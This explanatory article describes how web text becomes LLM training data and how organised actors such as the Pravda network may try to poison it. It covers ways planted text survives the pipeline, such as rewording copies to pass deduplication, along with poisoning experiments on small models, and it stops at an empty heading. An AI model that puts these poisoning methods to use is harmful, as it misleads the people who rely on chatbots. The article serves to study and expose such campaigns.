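# Deliberate manipulation of AI training text by organised actors, and how it differs from ordinary bias

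## How does web text become training data, and what counts as manipulating it?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a training corpus, a body of text that now often runs to trillions of words. Most of those words come from the public web, where anyone can publish, so anyone who wants chatbots to repeat a particular account of a war, a product or a medicine can try to get that account into the text the next model learns from. Some governments, firms and organised groups have tried this or are suspected of it. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Russian news in bulk. Corpora also contain a good deal of text written only to persuade human readers, along with ordinary writing that has unplanned slants and mistakes.

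Publishing a page does not put it into a model, and most pages never get there.

### From web page to model

Before a news article on the web can become training data, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, has to find it. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, but many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has scanned the web since 2008 and gives its copies away. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

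A web crawl collects only a sample of the web. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) treats each crawl as a partial draw from a population of pages that keeps changing. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl tells site owners that its crawler prioritises sites with high "harmonic centrality", a score that rises as fewer links separate a site from the rest of the web. A publisher can therefore hope to get a site crawled more often by building links to it.

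The crawler saves a page's code, and a second program extracts the readable text, of which there is often little. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures across the archive, of which 58% yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. The choice of extraction program also affects what survives. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a corpus made from Common Crawl, reports that switching to a program called jusText raised the yield of high-quality text by 28.6% on an automatic measure. Some attempts to plant text would fail at this stage. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that automatically placed advertisements do not appear in the extracted text, but readers' comments mostly do.

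Filtering and deduplication, the removal of poor and repeated pages, then cut the collection down. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the count at each step. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies brought the number to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as one article on several domains under different headers, brought it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages and took out another 14% of the text, leaving 9.7 billion documents, just under 4% of the original number. (Some of the lost pages live on, of course, in the one copy that the developers kept.)

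A publisher who puts an identical article on a thousand sites ends up with roughly one copy in Olmo 3's pool, because its developers remove duplicates. Rewording each copy would work better, since the software that looks for near-copies compares wording. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another open model, whose developers instead treat the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality. They give a document with two to five copies a weight of 3, rising to 10 for one with more than a thousand, though documents in that top band made up only 0.003% of the mix. FineWeb, a large public corpus made from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that several crawls capture can count several times. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion;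 deduplicating across the whole collection would have left 58 million.

The surviving pages get a quality score that measures form. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that some older corpora kept pages that resembled Wikipedia. The Olmo 3 team trained its classifier to prefer text like chatbot conversations and answers from a forum for simple explanations, using ordinary web text as the negative examples. Neither method checks facts, so a well-written false article should score about as well as a well-written true one.

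The next step is mixing, which means choosing how much of each source the model will train on. *Olmo 3* sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used their test results to predict the best blend for the large model. It repeated the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, processes the mixed text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training thus reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all tokens xₜ in the corpus. This sum includes no measure of whether a sentence is true. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then train to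 act as an assistant.

### What open corpora are made of

Dolma 3 is the text collection behind Olmo 3. Before mixing, Common Crawl supplied about 97% of its documents and Wikipedia 0.067%, according to Graf and colleagues. *Olmo 3* reports that the 5.93 trillion tokens the developers selected for pretraining were 76.1% Common Crawl, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% computer code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together made up 0.04% of tokens, about the same share as before mixing, so the mixing gave them no extra weight. Other open corpora are also mostly web text, which makes up over 95% of tokens for Olmo 3's predecessor, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and roughly 80% in *OPEN-1B* (2026).

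A small source with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia, can matter far more than its size suggests, though how much more depends on the training recipe, which is often secret. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model trained with a weight of 8 on Wikipedia and other curated sources, compared with 4 on the best pages of a rescored web corpus and 1 on the middling ones. In *K2-V2*, Wikipedia and an extended version of it make up about 1.8% of the mix, roughly forty times the share in Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 team also used Wikipedia after pretraining, in a short second stage of 100 billion tokens, 3% of which were reading-comprehension questions that another model had written from Wikipedia passages.

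### Why outsiders cannot inspect closed models

Anyone can check the figures above because a few developers publish their data. *OPEN-1B* describes an extreme case, in which one published starting number completely determines the order of the training text, so an auditor could reconstruct which text the model was trained on and when. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish neither their training data nor their full training procedure.

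*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the size of the fall deserves some caution because the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies between editions. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and companies have been secretive about it in all three editions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download and run their flagship models for free, yet they averaged 30. They release the models' parameters, but nobody can work out a list of training sources from those.

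Researchers have to infer what closed models were trained on from what is known about open ones. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, cited by Common Crawl, found filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive in the training data of 64% of 47 language models. A website with thousands of pages in the archive may well have reached closed models too, but without the filters and weights, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its text was used.

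### Learned in training or fetched on the spot

A chatbot can repeat a claim that its model never learned in training. Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question, add the pages they find to the model's input, and generate an answer from them. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, and if a page disappears from the search results, it stops influencing answers. A claim learned from the training corpus remains as a tendency in the model until the developer trains it away or replaces the model.

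Li and colleagues tested retrieval alone, with no further training. They gave models articles from one country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, and the answers moved toward that country's claims. Anyone who saw only the answers could easily have attributed the shift to the training data.

The most direct way to find out whether a text was used in training is to search the training corpus. Li and colleagues compiled 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets and extracted the pages at those addresses from FineWeb. Such a search proves that the pages are in the corpus, but it works only where the corpus is public. For a closed model, researchers can test for memorisation by entering the opening of a passage and checking whether the model continues it nearly word for word. If it does, and the passage is long and distinctive, the model most likely trained on that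 passage or another copy of it. A failure is much weaker evidence that it did not, because models reproduce only a small part of what they trained on. Some developers also use software to rephrase web text before training, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes, so the original wording may never reach the model. Researchers can use subtler statistical tests to look for traces of text that the model cannot recite. Checking whether those tests work requires a model whose corpus is known, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses OLMo 2 for this.

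A cited link is evidence that the chatbot retrieved that page for that answer, but the model may also have learned the claim in training. Asking again with web search switched off helps to separate the two. Sometimes the date the claim first appeared is enough. Olmo 3's web text for pretraining ends on 31 December 2024, so it cannot contain a claim that first appeared in 2025.

### What counts as deliberate manipulation

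Deliberate manipulation of training text meets three criteria, and often a fourth. First, someone intends the text to shape what readers or models believe. Second, the people who produce it work under common direction rather than agreeing independently. Third, they have more resources than an individual, such as paid staff, a network of sites or the authority of a state. Fourth, they often conceal who is behind the text, although some governments and firms campaign openly.

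The list leaves out falsehood because a campaign can mislead with well-chosen true statements. This makes the definition broad enough that a health ministry's vaccination drive meets the three required criteria as surely as a disinformation campaign does. "Manipulation" here describes how text came to exist, and whether it does harm is a separate judgement.

Resources are the least reliable criterion. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who posts comments on thousands of pages with ordinary browser-automation software, which one person could run from home. The criterion still distinguishes a ministry from a blogger with strong opinions, but cheap automation is narrowing the gap between them.

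Measured against these criteria, the text in a corpus falls into four kinds:

- Text aimed at models. Its publishers want to change what chatbots say. The methods include LLM grooming (mass publication with that aim), generative engine optimisation (writing and formatting pages so that chatbots find and cite them) and data poisoning (placing text in a corpus in order to change how a model trained on it behaves).
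- Covert or paid text aimed at people, for instance a research paper that a company's hired writers drafted under a professor's name, or Wikipedia articles that a group edits while hiding its common direction. Models pick it up as a by-product.
- The output of a state-controlled press, which a government directs, usually in the open and usually for human readers.
- Uncoordinated text, which is everything else. Its skew and error are ordinary bias.

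The term "state media" is too broad to define the state-controlled press, because it covers every outlet that a government owns, runs or funds, including the BBC as well as Russia's RT. Li and colleagues rely on State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. It classes China's Xinhua, Qatar's Al Jazeera and, since 2025, the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, and France 24 as independent. "State-coordinated media" is a separate category that covers news text a government has scripted or selected, wherever it appears, including in private newspapers. Even controlled outlets publish some text that isn't meant to persuade, such as football results. An article's category can also change before it reaches a corpus, if a second publisher copies it from a state newspaper onto sites meant for crawlers.

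A contract, a leaked plan or a public statement can establish that someone intended to manipulate training text. Enormous output with hardly any visitors suggests that a site is written for machines, but this is weaker evidence of intent because a content farm that depends on search rankings can show the same pattern.

Did the text reach a corpus? For text that an outsider adds to other people's pages, Graf and colleagues write the probability as a product:

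P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

Whether outside text enters the training data depends on the chance that a page accepts it, the chance that it then appears in the crawler's extracted output, and the chance that it gets past the filters. A publisher with its own website doesn't need another site to accept its text, but the text must still be extracted and pass the filters.

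The hardest question is whether the planted text changed a model, because an answer that matches a planted claim may come entirely from retrieval, or from ordinary writers who happen to believe the same thing. The cleanest method is to train models that differ only in the suspect text. Graf and colleagues did this with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They added measured amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to praise of each. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a commercial model's own corpus.

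Whether a text ends up in training data and whether it was written to influence language models are separate questions. FineWeb contains millions of articles from state broadcasters, most of which show no sign of having been written with language models in mind, while deduplication may reduce a campaign written expressly for chatbots to a single page.

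## What bias and error does human text carry when nobody coordinates it?

A slant in a chatbot's answers points to a campaign only if ordinary text would not have produced the same slant. Ordinary text produces many slants because millions of people who have never met write about the same subjects, leave out the same facts and repeat the same mistakes. Developers then filter this text in ways that favour some writers over others.

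If these habits were random, a bigger corpus would take care of them. Suppose every document gives an estimate of some quantity, and document i is off by b + εᵢ. Here b is an error that all the writers share, while εᵢ is peculiar to one document and has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The average of n independent documents then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. Pretraining pulls a language model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus, although the model doesn't literally average documents. An error that most writers share should therefore survive, while one-off slips should have little effect. Most typing mistakes are one-off slips, which is presumably why models trained on a badly spelled web can spell.

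### Who writes, and what they leave out

Wikipedia is a good place to study the writers, because it has surveyed them and developers value its text. The Pew Research Center (2026) describes its contributors as largely volunteers. According to Wikipedia's article on its own community, the site had about 129 million registered accounts in April 2026, but only around 633,000 of them, or one in 200, had made an edit in the previous 30 days.

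Most Wikipedia editors are men. In a 2008 survey of 43,793 contributors, 86% were male and 13% female. A later study corrected for possible differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't, and estimated that 84% of English Wikipedia's editors in 2008 were male. A worldwide survey in 2011 found that 91% were. According to Wikipedia's page on editor demographics, 20% of editors in 2011 lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America. These figures are about fifteen years old, so the mix may have changed. A lopsided group of authors doesn't prove that any given article is lopsided, but it does affect which articles exist and how long they are, and recruiting more editors of the same kind would not change that.

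Language also limits whose writing is included. According to the demographics page, 76% of editors work mainly on the English edition, and some corpora, such as Olmo 3's, keep only English web pages.

Even a perfectly representative set of authors would describe the world badly, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) explains that Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in 2013 how this affects software that learns only from text, since writers pass over common facts and dwell on the unusual. For example, a plane crash gets hundreds of articles while a safe landing gets none. Gordon and Van Durme measured the effect by counting short word sequences in large text collections, and found it especially relevant to text from the internet.

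Colour is a convenient test of reporting bias because researchers can ask people what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A shopper asking for bananas has no reason to say that they are yellow, but might well mention that they are green. The study collected people's judgements of the typical colours of objects in a dataset called CoDa and compared them with the colour words that appear near those objects in text. The text matched people's judgements less well for objects with a single typical colour than for objects with several.

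Models pick this up. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that every model it tested gave answers closer to the colour frequencies in Wikipedia than to people's judgements in CoDa, and that larger models did no better. Liu and colleagues tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and concluded that very large models can overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from which words appear next to each other. Both results would make sense if a large enough model can infer from indirect evidence what nobody states outright, but neither study proves this explanation.

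All of these models are now old, so the finding about colour may not apply to current systems. *Visual Commonsense* also found that models trained on both images and text did better than models trained on text alone, whereas using a larger model of the same kind had not helped. People have the same difficulty when they can rely only on text and speech. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the limited information in sighted people's speech.

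### Large errors without a campaign

Some text is wrong, and one person can write a great deal of it. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that much of the Scots edition of Wikipedia was not in Scots. An American teenager who did not speak the language had written about 20,000 of its articles, roughly a third of the edition. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) describes an enthusiast with a "genuine desire to promote Scots" who started at 12 and built on early misconceptions for years.

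The Centre's dates are not quite consistent. It says the editor started around 2008 and was 19 in 2020, but a 19-year-old in 2020 would have turned 12 in about 2013. The technology site Verdict also starts its count of more than 100,000 edits in 2013.

The contributor took English articles and replaced individual words using an online dictionary, so the result kept English grammar and most of its vocabulary. In one example quoted in the magazine Mental Floss, a village is "larger than a hamlet but smawer than a toun". The edition had only 10 to 20 administrators and editors, too few to check someone so productive. Some members of the Scots community had complained for years before the Reddit post drew attention to the problem.

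This would be hard to tell from sabotage by the text alone. The author meant well, but any model that learned Scots from Wikipedia before the clean-up still learned a good deal of respelled English. More than 100 people offered to help rewrite the articles, and Wikipedia's editors deleted many of the pages. Deleting them didn't remove the copies that dataset builders had already made.

Software let a few users quickly add more than a million unchecked translations to the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia. They put English text into simple templates and ran it through Google Translate. At the start of 2024, the edition had 1.62 million articles, about 400,000 more than the main Arabic edition. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) found that one account had created 88.57% of these articles and a second another 6.99%. Only 736,158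 of the edition's articles, fewer than half, contained at least 50 words.

This is a clear case where more text did not help. Alshahrani and colleagues scored the three Arabic-language editions for variety of vocabulary, using a measure designed to allow for differences in length. The Moroccan edition, with fewer than 10,000 articles, scored 89.8, Standard Arabic scored 71.2, and Egyptian Arabic, which has the most articles, scored 45.7. The site's records did not reveal the problem because the two accounts belonged to registered users, so the Egyptian edition's articles counted as 100% human-created. Wikipedia's global administrators had already removed both users' administrator rights in May 2020 for mass-creating articles.

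In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every non-English edition of Wikipedia as if it were untidy web text. They removed characters from the wrong writing system, then exact copies of articles, then near-copies, defined as pairs with a similarity score above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three steps removed 29.36% of all articles but only 11.68% of the characters, because most of the discarded articles were very short.

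The losses varied widely between languages. Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles because they were exact copies, many containing only the word for "Reference". Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles as near-copies, which software had produced by repeatedly filling in the same template. The large Swedish and Dutch editions lost 47% and 35%. But a small edition isn't necessarily a bad one, since 113 editions in the languages with the least available data were in the top quality group. Tatariya and colleagues suggest that dedicated communities look after those 113 editions.

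Repetition is a fairly harmless fault. A templated sentence about a Ghanaian village may be true, and a developer can easily remove the copies. Models trained on the cleaned editions mostly matched or beat models trained on the raw ones, with the largest gains in the worst editions. The false Scots articles are a harder problem because each one was different and used the right alphabet. Tatariya and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss English articles in editions that use the Latin script, and it would presumably also miss English with altered spelling.

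A newer audit, *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), gives a lower overall figure. It compares how Wikipedia's language editions treat the same subjects, and it flagged 13.3% of 889 articles for signs of machine production. Swahili had the highest rate, at 41.5% (44 of 106 articles), followed by Hindi at 15% and Vietnamese at 13%, while most European editions were at 7% or less. The audit flagged articles that came from Wikipedia's own translation tool, and articles whose creator or most frequent recent editors had usernames ending in "bot". The two Egyptian accounts had ordinary usernames, so the second test would have missed them. The 13.3% is therefore best read as a minimum, and it covers a selected set of subjects rather than whole editions. Leaving out the flagged articles hardly affected the study's main result, changing the average difference in how editions framed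 religion from 0.034 to 0.032.

Better translation software doesn't remove the risk, because people use it in languages it handles badly. The Wikimedia Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition partly because machine-made text had often been nonsense that could misrepresent the language, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. The text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to the edition over two decades. With so little other text available, a translation system may well be trained on pages that an earlier system produced, and repeat their errors.

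When few people write online in a language, there is little correct text to outweigh a mistake. Any one large supplier of text also has more influence, whether it is a hobbyist, a state broadcaster or an organised group that takes over a Wikipedia edition.

### What the filters prefer

Quality filters that reward resemblance to Wikipedia, or to some other reference text, often work by perplexity. Developers train a small language model on the reference text, then compute the perplexity of each web page:

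perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens on the page. A page scores low when the small model predicts each next word well, and the filter keeps low-scoring pages. A page written in a dialect missing from the reference text will score high however sensible its content, because the small model was not trained on that dialect's grammar or words.

Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, another web-based collection, tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that result, also cites 2024 work showing that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and subjects.

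Word lists can be just as selective. C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, dropped pages that contained any term on a block list. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that this removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that more recent open corpora also often underrepresent this variety, and that the text they do include often misrepresents how its speakers use it.

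The filters mostly fail to keep out abuse, which makes this loss harder to justify. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) scored documents with a classifier trained on high-quality text and found that most of the toxic content survived. Such a filter can therefore discard a harmless page in an unfamiliar dialect and keep an abusive one in tidy standard English.

The bias towards educated prose can be unintended. A developer who picks Wikipedia as the filter's reference usually wants better test scores. The filter applies the same preference to every page it processes, so running more of the web through it only produces more text with the same bias.

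### The political balance of training text

People most readily suspect manipulation in politics, so it matters what political content an ordinary corpus contains. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, randomly sampled the text behind three open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their corpora do not overlap, so shared documents could not explain a shared slant. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each corpus.

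Two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" covering both non-political and centrist text. If one label was partisan and the other neutral, the document kept the partisan label. If one was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the document kept the label from the model that had done better in tests.

| Collection | Where the developers used it | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
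|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, short second stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, assistant training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Ranked pairs of answers | Olmo 3, assistant training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

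Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row, but partisan text of either kind is scarce. It makes up 5.4% of the first four collections on average and about 2.5% of the two that turn the base model into an assistant. Someone who wanted to shift models' output on a political issue would be competing only with this partisan text, or the part of it about that issue, rather than the whole corpus.

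The direction of the imbalance looks reliable, but its exact size is less certain. On a test set of American news articles with human labels, the classifier correctly identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, which suggests the true ratio is higher than the table shows. However, it also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as partisan. Neutral documents make up about 94% of a real corpus, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could account for a fair part of the 5.4%.

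As a check, Ceron and colleagues labelled well-known news outlets by the political leaning of their articles, then counted documents from those outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three collections that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning.

A ratio of 1 between left-wing and right-wing text would not show that the text is unbiased, because no one can say what the correct proportion is. Ceron and colleagues expressly do not argue for equal numbers. They also counted documents regardless of who wrote them, so the totals include lobby groups' press releases as well as private blogs. The figures describe the mixture that a model learns from, including any organised persuasion already in it.

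Dolma 3 contains about nine times as much data as the Pile, and its ratio is lower, but it still leans the same way. The four pre-training collections leaned the same way on each of eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, with an average correlation of 0.96. Sampling error is negligible by comparison, as the 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3's ratio runs from 1.73 to 1.82.

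To test whether the models share these positions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement to the models in six wordings, each with twelve sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers per combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. From these answers they gave each model a score between −1 and 1 on each of the eight issues. They scored the training text as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents that support and oppose a policy.

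The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and its main corpus, so the match was there before anyone trained the model to be an assistant. It was 0.96 after training on the example conversations. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because it gave many unusable answers.

Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, one per issue, and the confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The corpora are also similar, and if they all lean the same way on the same issues, a model's positions will tend to match any of them, including those it never saw. Models that absorb the politics of their training text would be expected to produce this correlation, but Ceron and colleagues themselves say it does not show that changing the text would change the model.

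## What has the Pravda network done, and how much of it has reached training data?

The Pravda network clearly has an organiser, unlike most slanted text on the web. One Russian web company built its near-identical sites, which copy pro-Russian posts and news reports around the clock and machine-translate them. It is much less certain whether the operators want language models to learn this text, or whether any model has.

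### From local news to dozens of languages

The network became widely known through *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online. The agency started from one French-language site and found 192 others that shared its servers, page code or design. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013 onwards, carries local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, much of it about sport and festivals. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in and around Ukraine, which carried far more about the war than the older sites did. In June 2023 they launched five sites named Pravda, the Russian word for "truth", in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

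VIGINUM's second report, published later in February 2024, traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, Crimea. VIGINUM found old copies of the sites that carried either TigerWeb's logo beside the Russian words for "development and technical support" or the email address of its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. In 2015 and 2016 Shevchenko worked for a company under Crimea's regional information ministry, which built websites celebrating Russia's annexation of the peninsula. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that the EU sanctioned him in July 2025.

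Who pays for the network is unknown. VIGINUM suspects TigerWeb works for a client. It also noticed similarities between the network and Inforos, a group of sites that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence. For instance, both networks nearly stopped creating sites at the end of 2013 and started again around the beginning of 2019. VIGINUM says it cannot confirm a direct link.

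The sites do no reporting. Software copies text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates it where necessary. The translation is often crude. One French article called the politician Catherine Colonna "the Column". *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, an April 2025 analysis by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, lists the sources that the sites credit. The state news agency TASS leads with 136,000 articles, followed by RIA Novosti with 99,000. One French-language Telegram channel accounts for 53,600, almost as many as the state broadcaster RT.

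The German edition relies even more on Telegram. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, found in 2026 that Telegram channels made up 80% of its sources, according to Centrum.cz. Some of these channels belong to Russian state media, and others have names such as "Lame Duck". Şimşek (2026) reports in *Russia’s AI disinformation campaign linked to Israel-based think tank* that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts for several Telegram channels, one of them also called Lame Duck. If this is the same channel, ChatGPT may have written some of the German edition's text.

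The network kept growing after VIGINUM exposed it. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by a US group that studies disinformation, counted 97 Pravda sites across 182 domains and subdomains. The new sites covered countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America, and others covered NATO and individual heads of state. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports at least 46 languages. Many sites added an English version, so the same English article could appear on the pages for both North Korea and Syria.

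### Where the figure of 3.6 million comes from

Accounts of the network usually give its 2024 output as 3.6 million articles. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) takes this figure from NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites. About a week earlier, the American Sunlight Project's report had given the same number as an estimated yearly rate.

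The group picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published over 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The total was 2,134, an average of 213.4 per site. At that rate, all 97 sites would publish about 3.8 million articles a year. The group reported the figure as "more than 3.6 million".

Ten sites are a small sample when their output varies this much. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 articles, more than the other nine combined, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million articles a year. But the sample missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The American Sunlight Project considers its figure an underestimate, though its announcement gives the rounder "at least 3 million".

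CheckFirst counted the articles directly, after working out how the sites' software delivers them and downloading the records through the same channel. It found 3.7 million published between the summer of 2023 and April 2025. At the American Sunlight Project's rate, about a million of them would date from 2025, which leaves far fewer than 3.6 million for 2024. The count omits some older sites and those for individual Ukrainian cities, so the true total is higher.

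NDR's later analysis covers only the German edition, which published more than 800,000 articles between June 2023 and June 2026. DFRLab had counted 376,700 articles for Germany by April 2025. If both figures describe the same site, it must have published about 1,000 articles a day over the next 14 months, but NDR found an average of only 100 a day in June 2026. Either output had fallen steeply by then or the two datasets cover different material.

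### Are language models the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" in its report on the network. The report concluded that the sites' most likely audience was automated, because the sites were hard to use and had few visitors. They had no search function, pictures overlapped, scrolling often failed, and articles contained translation errors such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites promoted had eight subscribers or fewer. Operators who wanted human readers would presumably have fixed the pages and advertised them.

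"Automated" includes both search engine crawlers and those that collect training text. The report is more careful about language models, saying that the network "may have been" built to flood them. Later accounts were less careful. Meduza reports that NewsGuard called influencing chatbots the main goal, and Baltic Sentinel attributes to the American Sunlight Project the claim that the articles were "explicitly designed to manipulate AI algorithms". No contract or instruction from the people who run the sites has come to light, so all of these claims are inferred from how the sites look and behave.

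The aim of ranking high in search results explains most of the same features. TigerWeb sells search promotion and advertises that it lifts clients' pages to the top of Google or Yandex. VIGINUM found that the French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but came top for an odd string of words about a Palestinian leader. A site with thousands of articles on minor events has a good chance of matching rare searches like this one. The site maps that help crawlers find Pravda's pages are also a standard tool for attracting search traffic.

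ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot be why the operators started, because Shevchenko had been setting up local news portals since 2013, and VIGINUM found no original content on those either. The release may have given them a new reason to continue. The American Sunlight Project points out that the Pravda sites appeared within months of it.

The network also gives Russian state media a way around bans. Several Western countries have blocked RT and Sputnik, but the Pravda sites publish the same material under another name. The five original sites averaged 31,000 visits each in November 2023, from 10,700 for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one. That is low for a news site, though not unreasonable for one that uses software to copy other people's work.

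Another possible explanation is that the operators mainly want to impress whoever pays them. If their client counts sites and articles rather than readers, they would have reason to build a network much like this one, including a Basque edition with no news about the Basque Country. Nobody has published evidence of such an arrangement, and low readership is weak evidence of the operators' aims, because copying is so cheap that even a small benefit of any kind would cover the cost of another site.

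These explanations are compatible, and trying to rank well in search now overlaps with trying to reach chatbots. When a chatbot searches the web, a page that ranks well can influence its answer without being in any training data.

Writers who think the network is targeting AI training often quote John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016 and publishes pro-Kremlin material there. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Dougan told a conference in Moscow that more varied information has a greater influence on "the training and the future AI". His remark shows that at least one pro-Kremlin publisher had the idea of influencing AI training, but the quoted words do not mention Pravda. VIGINUM's reports on who built the sites do not mention Dougan. Centrum.cz cites the view of EK Stratcom Centre, an organisation of Russian exiles, that he is apparently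 involved in the network's influence on AI, but the article gives no evidence for this.

The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. The Social Design Agency, a company that works for Vladimir Putin's presidential administration, is behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitates the websites of real news outlets. Germany's foreign ministry, the Auswärtiges Amt, describes hundreds of thousands of fake accounts on X that spread links to the campaign's articles. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* describes internal company documents that the German news site t-online obtained in 2026. One, titled "Projects 2026" and dated 15 January by its metadata, describes plans for a German-language clone of Wikipedia that already had more than 200,000 pages. The company wanted to feed about 500 hand-edited articles a month from the clone into AI platforms such as ChatGPT, so that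 the platforms would use those articles when answering in German.

Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who had studied an earlier leak from the company, has little doubt that the documents are genuine. They are good evidence of what the company intended, but they do not show that any AI developer has used the pages or that Pravda's operators share the plan. The known contact between Doppelgänger and Pravda is slight. From October 2023, VIGINUM saw 304 Doppelgänger accounts share six links to Pravda sites.

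### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

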